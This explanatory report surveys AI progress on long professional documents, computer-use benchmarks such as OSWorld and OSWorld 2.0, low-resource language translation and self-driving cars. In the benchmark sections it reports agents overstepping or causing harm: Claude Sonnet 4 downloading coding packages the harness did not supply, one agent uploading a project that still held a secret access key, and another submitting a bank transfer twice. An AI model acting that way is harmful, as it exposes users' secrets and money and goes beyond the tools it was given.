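Long professional documents also remain difficult, though the headline score makes the problem look worse than it is. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on documents such as dosage tables and financial filings. Fable 5 did best of four models but passed only 29.8% of the tasks, where passing means meeting every condition on an expert's list. In Anthropic's own run, Mythos 5 met 72.7% of the conditions without tools and 87.6% with them. If a model had an independent 73% chance of meeting each condition, it would pass only about 28% of tasks with four conditions.

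Reading a page as an image still seems harder for models than reading its text. OfficeQA Pro tests calculations based on old US Treasury bulletins. Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% when Anthropic supplied the text and 48.1% when Databricks, which made the test, supplied page images. In the next generation, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% with text and Fable 5 scored 57.9% with images. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two companies used different harnesses, but it shrank from 18 points to 9 while the score with text barely changed.

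## Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard

To edit a picture or file an expense claim on a computer, a model has to choose an action, find the right button, see what happened and carry on until the job is done. When Anthropic began selling this ability in October 2024, its model passed about one in seven tasks on the main test, OSWorld. By August 2026, its Claude Fable 5 passed about six in seven.

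### One task, click by click

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks in programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and the image editor GIMP. For each task, a model receives an instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs the Linux system Ubuntu. Most developers leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive.

In one task, an image is open in GIMP, and the user wants the background layer filled with green and the object layer left alone. The harness sends the model a screenshot. The model finds the background layer in a list and writes a line of Python, such as `pyautogui.click(1712, 655)`, to click at its coordinates. The harness runs the code and sends a new screenshot. If the object layer is highlighted instead, the model can click again. Once the background layer is selected, the model clicks the colour swatch, types the code for green, confirms,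 opens the Edit menu and chooses the fill command. The task takes six actions, which is typical of the test, according to a review by Epoch AI.

When the model reports that it has finished, a grading program checks whether the machine is in the required state. The method doesn't affect the grade, so the model can use a keyboard shortcut or a script instead of clicking. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the model passes those by reporting that they are impossible.

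Small errors add up over a long task. A model that gets each action right 90% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, would complete 53% of six-action tasks (0.9^6). At 99% it would complete 94% of them, but only 5% of 300-action tasks.

### Recorded sessions and practice computers

Developers can teach a model to operate a computer by recording people at work. Each recording pairs screenshots with the actions the person took next, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to choose the same actions. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, attributes the success of UI-TARS and OpenCUA mainly to large collections of these recordings. The two were then the most successful models with published methods. Public recordings were scarce and mostly covered phones and websites. Recordings of competent people also probably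 contain few examples of recovering from the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

A model can learn to recover from mistakes in reinforcement learning environments, such as the hundreds of copied websites that OpenAI bought. The reward usually depends on the final state, so a model that makes a mistake and corrects it can still earn the reward.

The reward is harder to build than it looks. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before releasing it, but still received about 300 reports of problems. Fixing them took around ten people two months. Some graders rejected correct solutions that nobody had anticipated. In training, an error like that would teach the model to avoid a method that works.

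Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, automated much of this work. For each of 33 desktop programs, an AI agent writes an inspector that reads the program's internal state, for example by opening a saved spreadsheet or using a browser's debugging channel. The system then generates tasks whose results the inspector can check, along with the files they need. The reward is

R = checks passed / total checks

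with about seven checks per task.

An inspector can catch errors that may not show in a screenshot, such as when a model types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. On 120 completed attempts, the inspectors gave the same verdict as human judges 113 times, while a language model judging mainly from screenshots did so 95 times. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues traced 76 wrong verdicts to faults in the inspectors' checks, and their system repaired 68 of these automatically.

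Wei and colleagues designed their system for both training and testing, but they used their 1,000 tasks only to test existing models. If the system works as well for training, practice environments for ordinary desktop software will become much cheaper, and so will training models to use a neglected program.

### From 12% to 86%

In April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the OSWorld tasks, while college students completed 72.36%. According to Xie and colleagues, models failed mainly because they had trouble locating things on the screen and didn't know how to operate the software.

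Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024 as a feature of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model scored 14.9% using only screenshots (LLM Stats, *OSWorld Screenshot-only*) and 22.0% when allowed more steps (LLM Stats, *OSWorld Extended*). OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. By late July 2025, XLANG Lab had measured 43.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.76% for CoACT-1, which is built around existing models and can write code as well as click. CoACT-1's score closed 81% of the original gap between AI and people in 15 months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14.9% had closed only 4% of that gap, so almost all of the progress came after Anthropic's launch.

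Single models passed the human baseline in early 2026. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 just below it, at 66.3%. Wei and colleagues cite 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4. By June, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 85.4%, according to R&D World (2026). In the official August results, reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the best system of any kind scored 90.2%.

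The timing of the gains is consistent with targeted effort, but spillover from general improvements also contributed. OpenAI's o3, which XLANG Lab considers a general reasoning model without specific training for computer use, scored 23.0%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Claude 4 Sonnet, whose developer already sold a computer-use feature, scored 21 points higher than o3. The two models differ in other ways, so this gap only roughly indicates how much dedicated training added.

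The harness made an even larger difference. o3 scored 9.1% with fewer steps and 56.0% as part of a system called Agent S2.5. In such systems, one model often plans while another finds the buttons. Evidently o3 could often work out what to do but not where to click. GPT-4o had shown the same weakness on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of locating buttons in professional software.

### What an OSWorld score measures

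Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and found that a model could complete about 15% of them using only a terminal. In another 30%, scripts could replace much of the clicking. For example, in one task, the model must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can edit the file with a few lines of Python. Systems with coding tools scored considerably higher than those that could only click. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded the coding packages it needed even when the harness hadn't supplied a coding tool.

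Scripts can't explain the whole rise, however. Even if Fable 5 solved all the tasks that can be scripted, which make up 45% of the test, it must also have passed about 75% of the tasks that require using the screen (41/55) to score 86% overall. The same calculation gives a minimum of 29% for CoACT-1 a year earlier.

A model can sometimes complete more tasks by mouse and keyboard than with scripts. On 343 OpenComputer tasks that suit both methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% by mouse and keyboard and 67.2% from the command line. But the command line was more than four times as fast, taking 141 seconds per task instead of 622.

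Changes to the test make the record of scores over time less reliable. XLANG Lab says its July 2025 revision mostly changed the graders, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI found that the revision also changed most of the instructions, and that the team had since altered about another 10% of them. Roughly 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes its layout.

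Besides raising models' scores, repairs like these can make the human baseline outdated, because the students took the original test, where unclear instructions and faulty graders could lower their scores too. People would probably score above 72% on the current version, so the models may have overtaken them somewhat later than the record suggests.

Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. In one, the grader's answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the user asks to zoom out a little, and the grader accepts any reduction, even to 10%. Other instructions are merely ambiguous, such as a request to align a text box, which could mean the box or the words inside it. With this many faults, scores near 90% are probably close to the highest a model can legitimately get, so OSWorld is close to saturation. However, its tasks took people a median of only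 two minutes.

### OSWorld 2.0

The successor test has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model files an expense claim. The model reads the company's instructions, collects amounts from emailed receipts, matches them to bank charges and finds the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the model should claim. If the records conflict, the model should ask the user, played by another language model. The email, banking and other websites are copies that the researchers control, so changes to live sites can't break the tasks.

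Each task has about 27 checkpoints. A model completes a task if it passes every checkpoint, and its partial credit is the average share of checkpoints it passes. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit, although it scored about 83% on the original OSWorld. It must have averaged about 43% credit on the tasks it didn't complete, since (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) is about 0.43.

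The models usually failed because they forgot conditions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it, and rarely because they couldn't click or write code. Yen and colleagues found similar trouble with tracking changes in long texts. Less than 7% of the models' activity went to recovering from errors and repairing them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person under 45 minutes, but none that would take more than 163 minutes. Some agents also caused harm. For example, one uploaded a software project that still contained a secret access key.

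Changing the harness to allow batching raised completion somewhat. Claude models normally take one action per step and then see a new screenshot. With batching, they can send several actions together, such as clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter. Full completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2% for Opus 4.7 and from 18.5% to 20.6% for Opus 4.8. These gains amount to about five and two tasks, so chance may account for some of them, and Opus 4.7's partial credit didn't rise. Batching did cut the steps Opus 4.8 needed per task from about 190 to 103.

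In July 2026 Anthropic reported a much higher figure for Claude Opus 5, 70.57%, which is almost certainly a partial-credit score, although Anthropic called it a "first-attempt success rate". If it measured full completion, the record would have more than tripled in about a month. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, gives both measures for Opus 5 on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, and Anthropic's figure is close to the partial scores and far above the completion rates. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, also lists Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.8 as 55.7%, almost the same as the partial credit that Yuan and colleagues measured.

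Anthropic reported both measures in a table when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and Tabbit reproduces that table. The table below combines these results.

| Model and source | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Yuan and colleagues, June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Opus 5, Anthropic, July | not reported | 70.6% |
| Opus 5, Snorkel AI, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5, Snorkel AI, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% |
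| Opus 5, Anthropic, September | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Fable 5.1, Anthropic, September | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Both of Snorkel AI's results are for Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting with batching, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the 13-point difference in completion. Revisions to the test are one possible cause. Steel.dev notes that an August release changed tasks and grading, and that Anthropic made its own changes for the Fable 5.1 run.

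Anthropic's partial score for Opus 5 rose by 4.8 points between July and September, though the model was the same, and its score for Fable 5 rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. Changes to the test and its setup may therefore account for several points of the apparent progress since June. The models have still improved quickly, since even the lower of Snorkel AI's completion rates for Opus 5 is about 50% higher than the rate for Opus 4.8.

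Cost also fell. Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computation per task in its best run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost.

### Unfamiliar programs and operating systems

A developer could raise its model's OSWorld score by training heavily on the few programs in the test. OpenComputer, which covers 33 programs, helps check for this. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the OpenComputer tasks, compared with 75.0% on OSWorld, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 64.4%, compared with 72.5%. Most of the models' skill seems to carry over to other software.

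Small open models did far worse. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, which specialises in operating screens, fell from 52.3% on OSWorld to 5.7% on OpenComputer. Qwen-3.5-27B, a larger general model with a similar OSWorld score of 56.2%, still completed 32.3% of OpenComputer's tasks, so harder tasks alone don't explain the drop well. Specialisation may not be the main cause either, because Qwen-3.5-9B, a small general model, fell almost as steeply, from 41.8% to 7.8%. Small models may be able to learn the kinds of task in OSWorld without acquiring much general skill.

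For the largest models, changing the operating system matters more than changing the program. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 48 tasks for each of six platforms, plus 12 tasks that use both a desktop computer and an Android phone. The table shows the success rates of the three leading models and of people with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks before.

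| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |

All three models beat people on Linux, but even the best trailed people by 25.6 points on macOS and 33.5 on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Harder tasks probably don't explain the gaps, because Shen and colleagues adjusted the tasks so that people would need a similar number of steps on each platform, and people's scores varied little between platforms. Some of the models' errors would be serious in real use, such as when one agent submitted the same transfer twice in a simulated bank.

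Epoch AI had suspected that OSWorld's reliance on Linux wouldn't matter much. It expected developers to train on every major operating system, and thought that if they focused on more popular ones, OSWorld scores might even understate useful ability. The OS-Omni results suggest the opposite, since the models do best on Linux.

A likely reason is that Linux is the easiest system to practise on, though the link with practice is an inference. Anyone can run many copies of a Linux machine, while the macOS and iOS tasks in OS-Omni require Apple hardware. Phone controls such as scrolling date wheels may add to the difficulty, but a phone's interface can't be the only obstacle, since two of the three models beat people on Android.

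Some evidence suggests that training on one operating system helps on another, but only partly. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which adding recordings from a second system improved a model's results on the first. But a model trained only on the first system did worse on the second than a model trained on the second. If a shortage of practice is the main cause of the gap on Apple's systems, more Linux training will narrow it only slowly, and a laboratory that builds enough practice environments for Macs and iPhones should be able to narrow it much faster.

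## Translation and understanding of low-resource languages

A shortage of text holds AI models back in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. A low-resource language is one with little usable text to train on, however many people speak it. In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, Bapna, Caswell and colleagues at Google (2022) point out that Google Translate then supported Icelandic, Maltese and Corsican, each with fewer than a million native speakers, but not Bhojpuri, an Indian language with about 51 million, or Oromo, an Ethiopian one with about 24 million.

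Languages are just as unevenly represented on the web. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) notes that mC4, a large collection of web text, has about 9.7 trillion characters of English, over 92,000 times as many as of Yoruba, one of Nigeria's main languages.

The most useful text for translation is sentences paired with their translations in another language. In *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2024) call a language low-resource if it has fewer than a million such pairs. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) keep that threshold and add another at 40,000 pairs, roughly the size of the Bible plus one other source. They found that translation quality changes noticeably at both thresholds.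 For many languages, the Bible is the only translated text available.

### Finding and making training text

Developers begin by searching the web for text in the language, which is difficult because software that identifies languages makes many mistakes on rare ones. The web is also so large that even a small error rate can produce more mislabelled text than real text. In mC4, only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi, a major Indian language, were well-formed Marathi. Google's team used a simple rule to remove much of this noise, discarding any sentence that seemed to be in a different language from most of its page.

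They can then look for sentences that happen to be translations of each other. An encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and developers train it so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists in every language. But some sentences resemble almost everything, so Meta's team scored each candidate pair relative to its rivals:

score = s(x, y) / a

Here s(x, y) is the similarity of the two sentences, and a is the average similarity between each of them and its four closest matches in the other language. The team chose a cut-off of 1.06. A pair with a similarity of 0.80 passes if the average is 0.70, since its score is 1.14. If the average is 0.78, the pair scores only 1.03 and fails, because the match is hardly better than the alternatives. Costa-jussà and colleagues found more than 1.1 billion new pairs for 148 languages this way.

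Back-translation creates translation pairs when none exist. Suppose a developer has Wolof newspapers but no translations of them. An existing model translates the articles into rough English, and the developer trains a new model to turn the rough English back into the original Wolof. Most of the errors are in the English, so the new model still learns to write real Wolof. In a test by Alastruey and colleagues, adding back-translated text raised the chrF++ score for translation from English into low-resource languages from 17.0 to 20.8. This score measures how much the characters and words overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the smallest languages, back-translated text worked best when it made up only 10% or 20% of the training data.

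A model can learn to translate a language without seeing any translated sentences in it. Google trained one model on translated sentences in about 100 languages and on plain text in about 1,000 more. The model was trained on the plain text by filling in parts that the developers had hidden. Because the same network did both tasks, some of its translation ability carried over to the languages for which it had only plain text. The method's characteristic flaw is that the model confuses words that occur in similar contexts. For example, it translated "tiger" as "miniature crocodile".

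Training on one language can improve translation of related languages. In *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (Caswell, 2024), Google says its PaLM 2 language model more efficiently learned languages close to Hindi, such as Awadhi, and French-based creoles. Alastruey and colleagues also found that their model translated some languages with fewer than 1,000 sentence pairs well, apparently because they closely resemble a high-resource language.

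Paid translators supply the cleanest text, but only in small amounts. For Omnilingual MT, Meta commissioned translations of 605 paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences, into 109 low-resource languages. The English word "you" can mean one person or several, so the team gave translators notes on the context. Translators could also work from other languages, such as Spanish or Swahili, because the most fluent speakers of a small language often know a national language better than English. A developer can train a model on a small, clean collection like this to translate into English reasonably well, then use that model for back-translation.

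### How often the model sees each language

A model that drew its training examples at random would hardly ever see a small language. Developers therefore draw a language with n sentences in proportion to n^(1/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The share of language i is

nᵢ^(1/T) / Σ nⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the languages. Take two languages, one with 1,000 times as many sentences as the other. At T = 1, the smaller one gets 1/1,001 of the examples, or 0.1%. At T = 5, the larger one counts for only 1,000^(1/5), or about 3.98, so the smaller one's share rises to 1/4.98, or about 20%. At T = 100 it reaches 48%.

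The drawback is that at T = 5, the model sees each sentence in the smaller language about 250 times as often as each sentence in the larger one. It may overfit, memorising those sentences instead of learning the language. Chung and colleagues calculated that with a commonly used temperature of 3.33 and a trillion tokens of training, a model would go through the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. Of the three model sizes they trained, the smallest showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba and the largest showed a lot, so the problem gets worse as models grow. Their alternative, UniMax, limits how many times any text can repeat and divides the rest of the training evenly among the other languages. It did better than the temperature rule in their tests.

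Training one model on many languages can improve translation for those with little data but worsen it for those with the most, because they all share the model's limited capacity. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) compared one model for 102 languages with a separate model for each. For translation from English into the 25 languages with the least data, the shared model scored 6.2 BLEU when it sampled languages in proportion to their data (T = 1) and 12.8 when it sampled small languages more often (T = 5). The separate models scored 11.7. For translation into English at T = 5, the shared model scored 5.3 points higher than the separate models on the 25 languages with the least data and 3.8 points lower on the 25 with the most.

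*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) found that a sampling temperature of 1 or 2 often preserved performance on languages with a lot of training data without reducing it on languages with little, especially in larger models. The best temperature appears to depend on the model's size and on how unevenly the data are distributed across languages.

### From about 100 languages to 243

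Google's 2016 neural translation system served languages with plentiful translated text. In May 2022, the company used its thousand-language model to prepare 30 new languages with many speakers in Africa, South Asia and the Americas, and the translations were good enough to launch for 24 of them. This 80% success rate is useful because it includes the failures, which accounts of targeted effort usually leave out. However, Google had picked the 30 from more than 1,000 candidates, so they were probably among the more promising ones.

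Two months later, Meta published NLLB-200, a translation model for 202 languages, which Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) describe in *No Language Left Behind*. It has 54.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but some of its layers are split into parts called experts, and each token passes through only two experts in each of those layers. In the final layers, related languages tended to use the same experts, so training on one language could improve translation of related languages without interfering with unrelated ones.

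To reduce overfitting, the team introduced the most vulnerable languages late in training and randomly switched off some of the experts' output. In a test of these measures, the chrF++ score for translation into English rose from 52.5 to 56.4 for the languages with the least data but fell from 64.0 to 61.4 for high-resource languages.

The team's model scored 44% higher than the best earlier system, raising the average over about 10,000 language pairs from 16.7 to 24.0 on a variant of BLEU. Human raters gave its translations an average of 4.26 out of 5 across a sample of 55 translation directions, where 3 is acceptable. Four months after the model's release, Wikipedia editors were using it for 3.8% of their published machine-assisted translations, and those articles were deleted less often than articles translated with any other service.

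Google Translate's next large expansion, in June 2024, added 110 languages with a combined 614 million speakers. About a quarter were African, including Wolof, Luo and Fon. SiliconANGLE's *Google uses AI to bring 110 new languages to Translate* (2024) puts the new total at 243, more than double the number about two years earlier. Caswell gives no quality scores for the new languages, so the count doesn't show how well the system translates them.

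### Meta's system for 1,600 languages

Omnilingual MT, released in March 2026, translates from about 1,600 languages. Meta built it by further training Llama 3, a general language model, on web text, Bibles, dictionaries, back-translated sentences and paid translations. The resulting models have 1 to 8 billion parameters, yet they translate at least as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For neglected languages, dedicated training evidently helped more than using a much larger model.

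The table shows chrF++ scores on BOUQuET, a test that Meta wrote for 275 languages, with the languages grouped by the number of sentence pairs available for training. The Omnilingual MT figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model and direction | Over 50 million pairs | 1 to 50 million | 40,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, into English | 61.5 | 52.4 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
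| Omnilingual MT, into English | 65.1 | 53.5 | 38.7 | 27.6 |
| NLLB-200, from English | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| Omnilingual MT, from English | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 |

The largest gains, over 6 points in each direction, went to languages with 40,000 to 1 million pairs. Languages with less text gained only 1 or 2 points, which suggests that these methods need a minimum amount of real text. The score may understate the progress. When NLLB-200 didn't support a language, the researchers had it translate into a related one, and this may have raised its score because related languages share many sequences of characters.

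Human raters, who compared Omnilingual MT with the best other system in 57 translation directions, saw a bigger difference. For translation from better-resourced into low-resource languages, the average rating rose from 1.61 to 2.99 out of 5, closing 41% of the gap to a perfect score. Alastruey and colleagues say the overall improvement took many directions from "useless" to "useful", but only halfway to really good.

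Translating out of a small language is much easier than translating into it. The Omnilingual MT team estimates that its system produces passable English from 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB-200, but that both produce good English from only around 130. In the other direction, the output of other systems was close to random after their best 300 to 400 languages. Omnilingual MT stayed above that level for about 1,200, though text that is in the right language and better than random may still be useless to a reader.

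This comparison covers only open models, so leading proprietary ones may do better. In 2025, Meta also released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition system for over a thousand languages. Combining it with machine translation would allow speech translation on the same scale, which matters for languages that people speak but seldom write.

Work on individual languages can still bring quick gains. For 20 of the hardest ones, Meta's team trained the model further and gave it examples of similar translated sentences with each translation task. This raised its score from 24.1 to 29.3 when translating from English and from 29.9 to 36.7 when translating into English. Most of the gain into English came from the examples, and the extra training alone slightly lowered that score. For five better-resourced languages, the extra training alone cut the score into English from 48.4 to 42.7.

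*The African Languages Lab* (2025) started with a weaker model, a version of Llama with only 1 billion parameters. Before further training, the model averaged 8.1 chrF++ across 31 African languages and scored 2.0 on Wolof. Training on new data raised its scores for Swahili, Sesotho and Hausa by more than 40 points each.

### Understanding, knowledge and safety

A model that translates a language well doesn't necessarily do everything else well in it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes a test with seven tasks in 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. But averaged over all the tasks, every model did better in English, and translation into African languages was especially hard. The strongest models in the test, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, date from around early 2025,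 so the remaining gaps may have narrowed since.

Reasoning should carry over between languages more easily than knowledge. A model that understands a mathematics problem in Hausa can in principle solve it as it would in English. But if a fact about local law or farming appears only in Hausa, the model won't know it unless its training data included that text. In both cases, the model also has to write the answer in Hausa, which it does less well than understanding the language.

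Newer general models still have basic gaps. *AfroScope* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.7, a Gemini Pro model and GPT-5.4-mini could identify which African language a text was in. All three did worse than small programs built for the task.

Safety measures seem to lag too. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guard models, which check whether a conversation breaks a set of rules, on policies and examples from African settings. Every family of models scored highest in English, where the best model reached 98.6 out of 100. *UbuntuGuard* warns that such scores are misleading about how safe the systems are in low-resource languages. A company that tested its filter only in English could leave Yoruba speakers poorly protected without knowing it.

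Some safety skills improve as a side effect of translation research. Meta built a detector of abusive language, OmniTOX, on the encoder it had developed for Omnilingual MT. Across 30 languages, OmniTOX rated an abusive sentence above a harmless one 86% of the time on average, compared with 80% for Meta's previous detector and 50% for guessing. About nine-tenths of the overall improvement came from the better encoder. A version trained only on English and Spanish examples reached 82%. Results for single languages ranged from 66% to 97%, and Meta hasn't tested the other 1,570 or so languages that the detector is supposed to cover.

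Developers have begun to test some of these skills separately. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section each on knowledge across languages, factual honesty across languages, and whether the model defers to governments when someone writes in the local language.

Low-resource languages also need more tokens, the units into which models split text, to express the same content, because developers build token vocabularies mostly from well-resourced languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that a recent OpenAI vocabulary needs 1.9 times as many tokens for Yoruba as for English, and 7.4 times as many for Amharic, which has its own script. An input limit of 100,000 tokens therefore holds only as much Amharic text as about 13,600 tokens of English, and users who pay by the token pay 7.4 times as much for the same content. The gap can shrink quickly when developers work on it.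 Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta reduced its ratio for Amharic from 9.7 to 3.1, removing about three-quarters of the excess over English.

### Weak tests and automatic scores

Many of the figures for the smallest languages come from tests on Bible text. Meta trained Omnilingual MT on most of the Bible and kept the Gospel of John for testing because it differs most from the other Gospels. John is still close to the training text in style and subject, which probably helps Omnilingual MT more than its rivals. The language is also old and formal, so a model that translates it well might be no use for a conversation with a nurse. The counts of 440 languages with passable translations and 130 with good ones are also estimates, because the team used software to predict how people would have rated the translations.

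Scores based on overlap with a human translation miss errors that matter to readers. In one of Meta's examples, the Swedish translation of "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi with my family" lost the informal "man". Human raters scored it very low, but the automatic scores were high. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that none of their automatic measures can properly judge grammar or naturalness in rare languages. All the models sometimes wrote in the wrong language, so the team corrected most of the scores for this. The correction relies on language identification, which is least reliable for rare languages.

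Better translation tests take a long time to build. For FLORES-200, the test set that Meta built for NLLB-200, independent reviewers had to approve 90% of the human translations in each language. Preparing one language took 119 days on average and up to 287. Even with these carefully checked references, scores from a BLEU variant correlated only moderately (0.71) with human ratings.

Using another AI model to judge answers in low-resource languages isn't a reliable substitute for native speakers. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 both scored 100 answers from a language tutor in ten African languages. The native speakers usually gave higher marks, especially for linguistic accuracy and teaching quality, and the disagreement was larger for languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-5.2 was too harsh here, but a model that is weak in a language could just as easily miss mistakes.

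### Who collects and owns the data

Before building NLLB-200, Meta interviewed 44 speakers of 36 low-resource languages. More than half feared their language would become endangered without sustained effort. Some saw translation as a way to preserve their language, including an Igbo speaker who hoped more people would produce knowledge in Igbo. Most interviewees were immigrants in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology, so people who use the languages every day at home may have different views.

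Choosing which form of a language to support also affects its speakers. Romani has many dialects, and Google's system produces text closest to Southern Vlax Romani, with elements of other dialects. Caswell explains that Google favours the most commonly used varieties. A widely used translation service could make those varieties even more dominant.

In September 2026, 60 organisations signed a joint commitment aimed at enabling 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and Masakhane, a network that promotes research on African languages by Africans.

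The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the text of the commitment, calls for collecting data with consent, opening non-proprietary data to every developer, and returning value to communities through local ownership. These aims can conflict, because if a community's recordings are open to everyone, a large company can train on them without paying or asking again. The signatories plan to work out governance over the following year.

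The commitment also states that "the barrier is no longer the technology" and what remains is a decision to act. Meta's results partly support this, since dedicated work doubled the number of languages a model can translate into passable English. For languages with fewer than 40,000 sentence pairs, though, acting would mainly mean paying speakers to write, translate and record new material.

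## Domains that stayed slow despite heavy investment

Self-driving cars and general-purpose robots have improved slowly, even though companies have spent heavily on them for many years. By comparison, a developer that pays speakers of a small language to write and translate can have useful training text within months, for far less money. Researchers trying to protect image classifiers from deliberate tampering have also made slow progress despite sustained effort. AI models still fall short of an employer's standard on much professional work, even though laboratories now buy large numbers of office tasks for training.

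### Self-driving cars

Driverless vehicles improved very fast at first. The US defence research agency DARPA held a race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's came first. In November 2007, six vehicles finished a race through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules and share the road with human drivers. Google hired engineers from the winning teams and in 2009 began its own driverless car project, which is now the company Waymo.

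In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would put a car without a steering wheel into ride-hailing service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

Bloomberg estimated in 2022 that the self-driving industry had spent about $100 billion. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that year. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise, but stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, a year after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

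Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026, when it raised another $16 billion, it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu had reached about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Driverless taxi services arrived years late and only in selected cities.

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report how often a safety driver takes over from the software. Waymo went from one takeover per 1,244 miles in its first report, for 2015, to one per 29,945 miles in 2020, which is 4.6 doublings in five years, or a little under one a year. These figures are only a rough measure of improvement, because the companies choose where they test and have some say in which takeovers count. METR estimated a slower rate for Tesla's system.

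Improving from one failure in 1,000 miles to one in 1,000,000 means doubling the distance between failures about ten times, since 2^10 is 1,024. At Waymo's rate, that would take about 11 years. Progress may also get harder, because engineers learn from failures and will have fewer to study. In 100,000 miles of testing, they would see about 100 failures at the starting rate, but probably none at one in a million. The failures that remain also tend to have unrelated causes, so fixing one does little to prevent the others.

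Even proving that a car is safe takes an enormous amount of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. The answer is

−ln(0.05) / r

where r is the human rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That comes to 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

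Waymo's analysis of 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. US traffic normally causes only one or two deaths over that distance, so the record was still too short to conclude much about deaths.

Waymo's self-driving cars continued to have trouble with unusual situations. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the road to wait for remote staff to confirm what to do. In Austin that autumn, Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, in some cases after the company had changed the software to prevent it.

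### Robot manipulation

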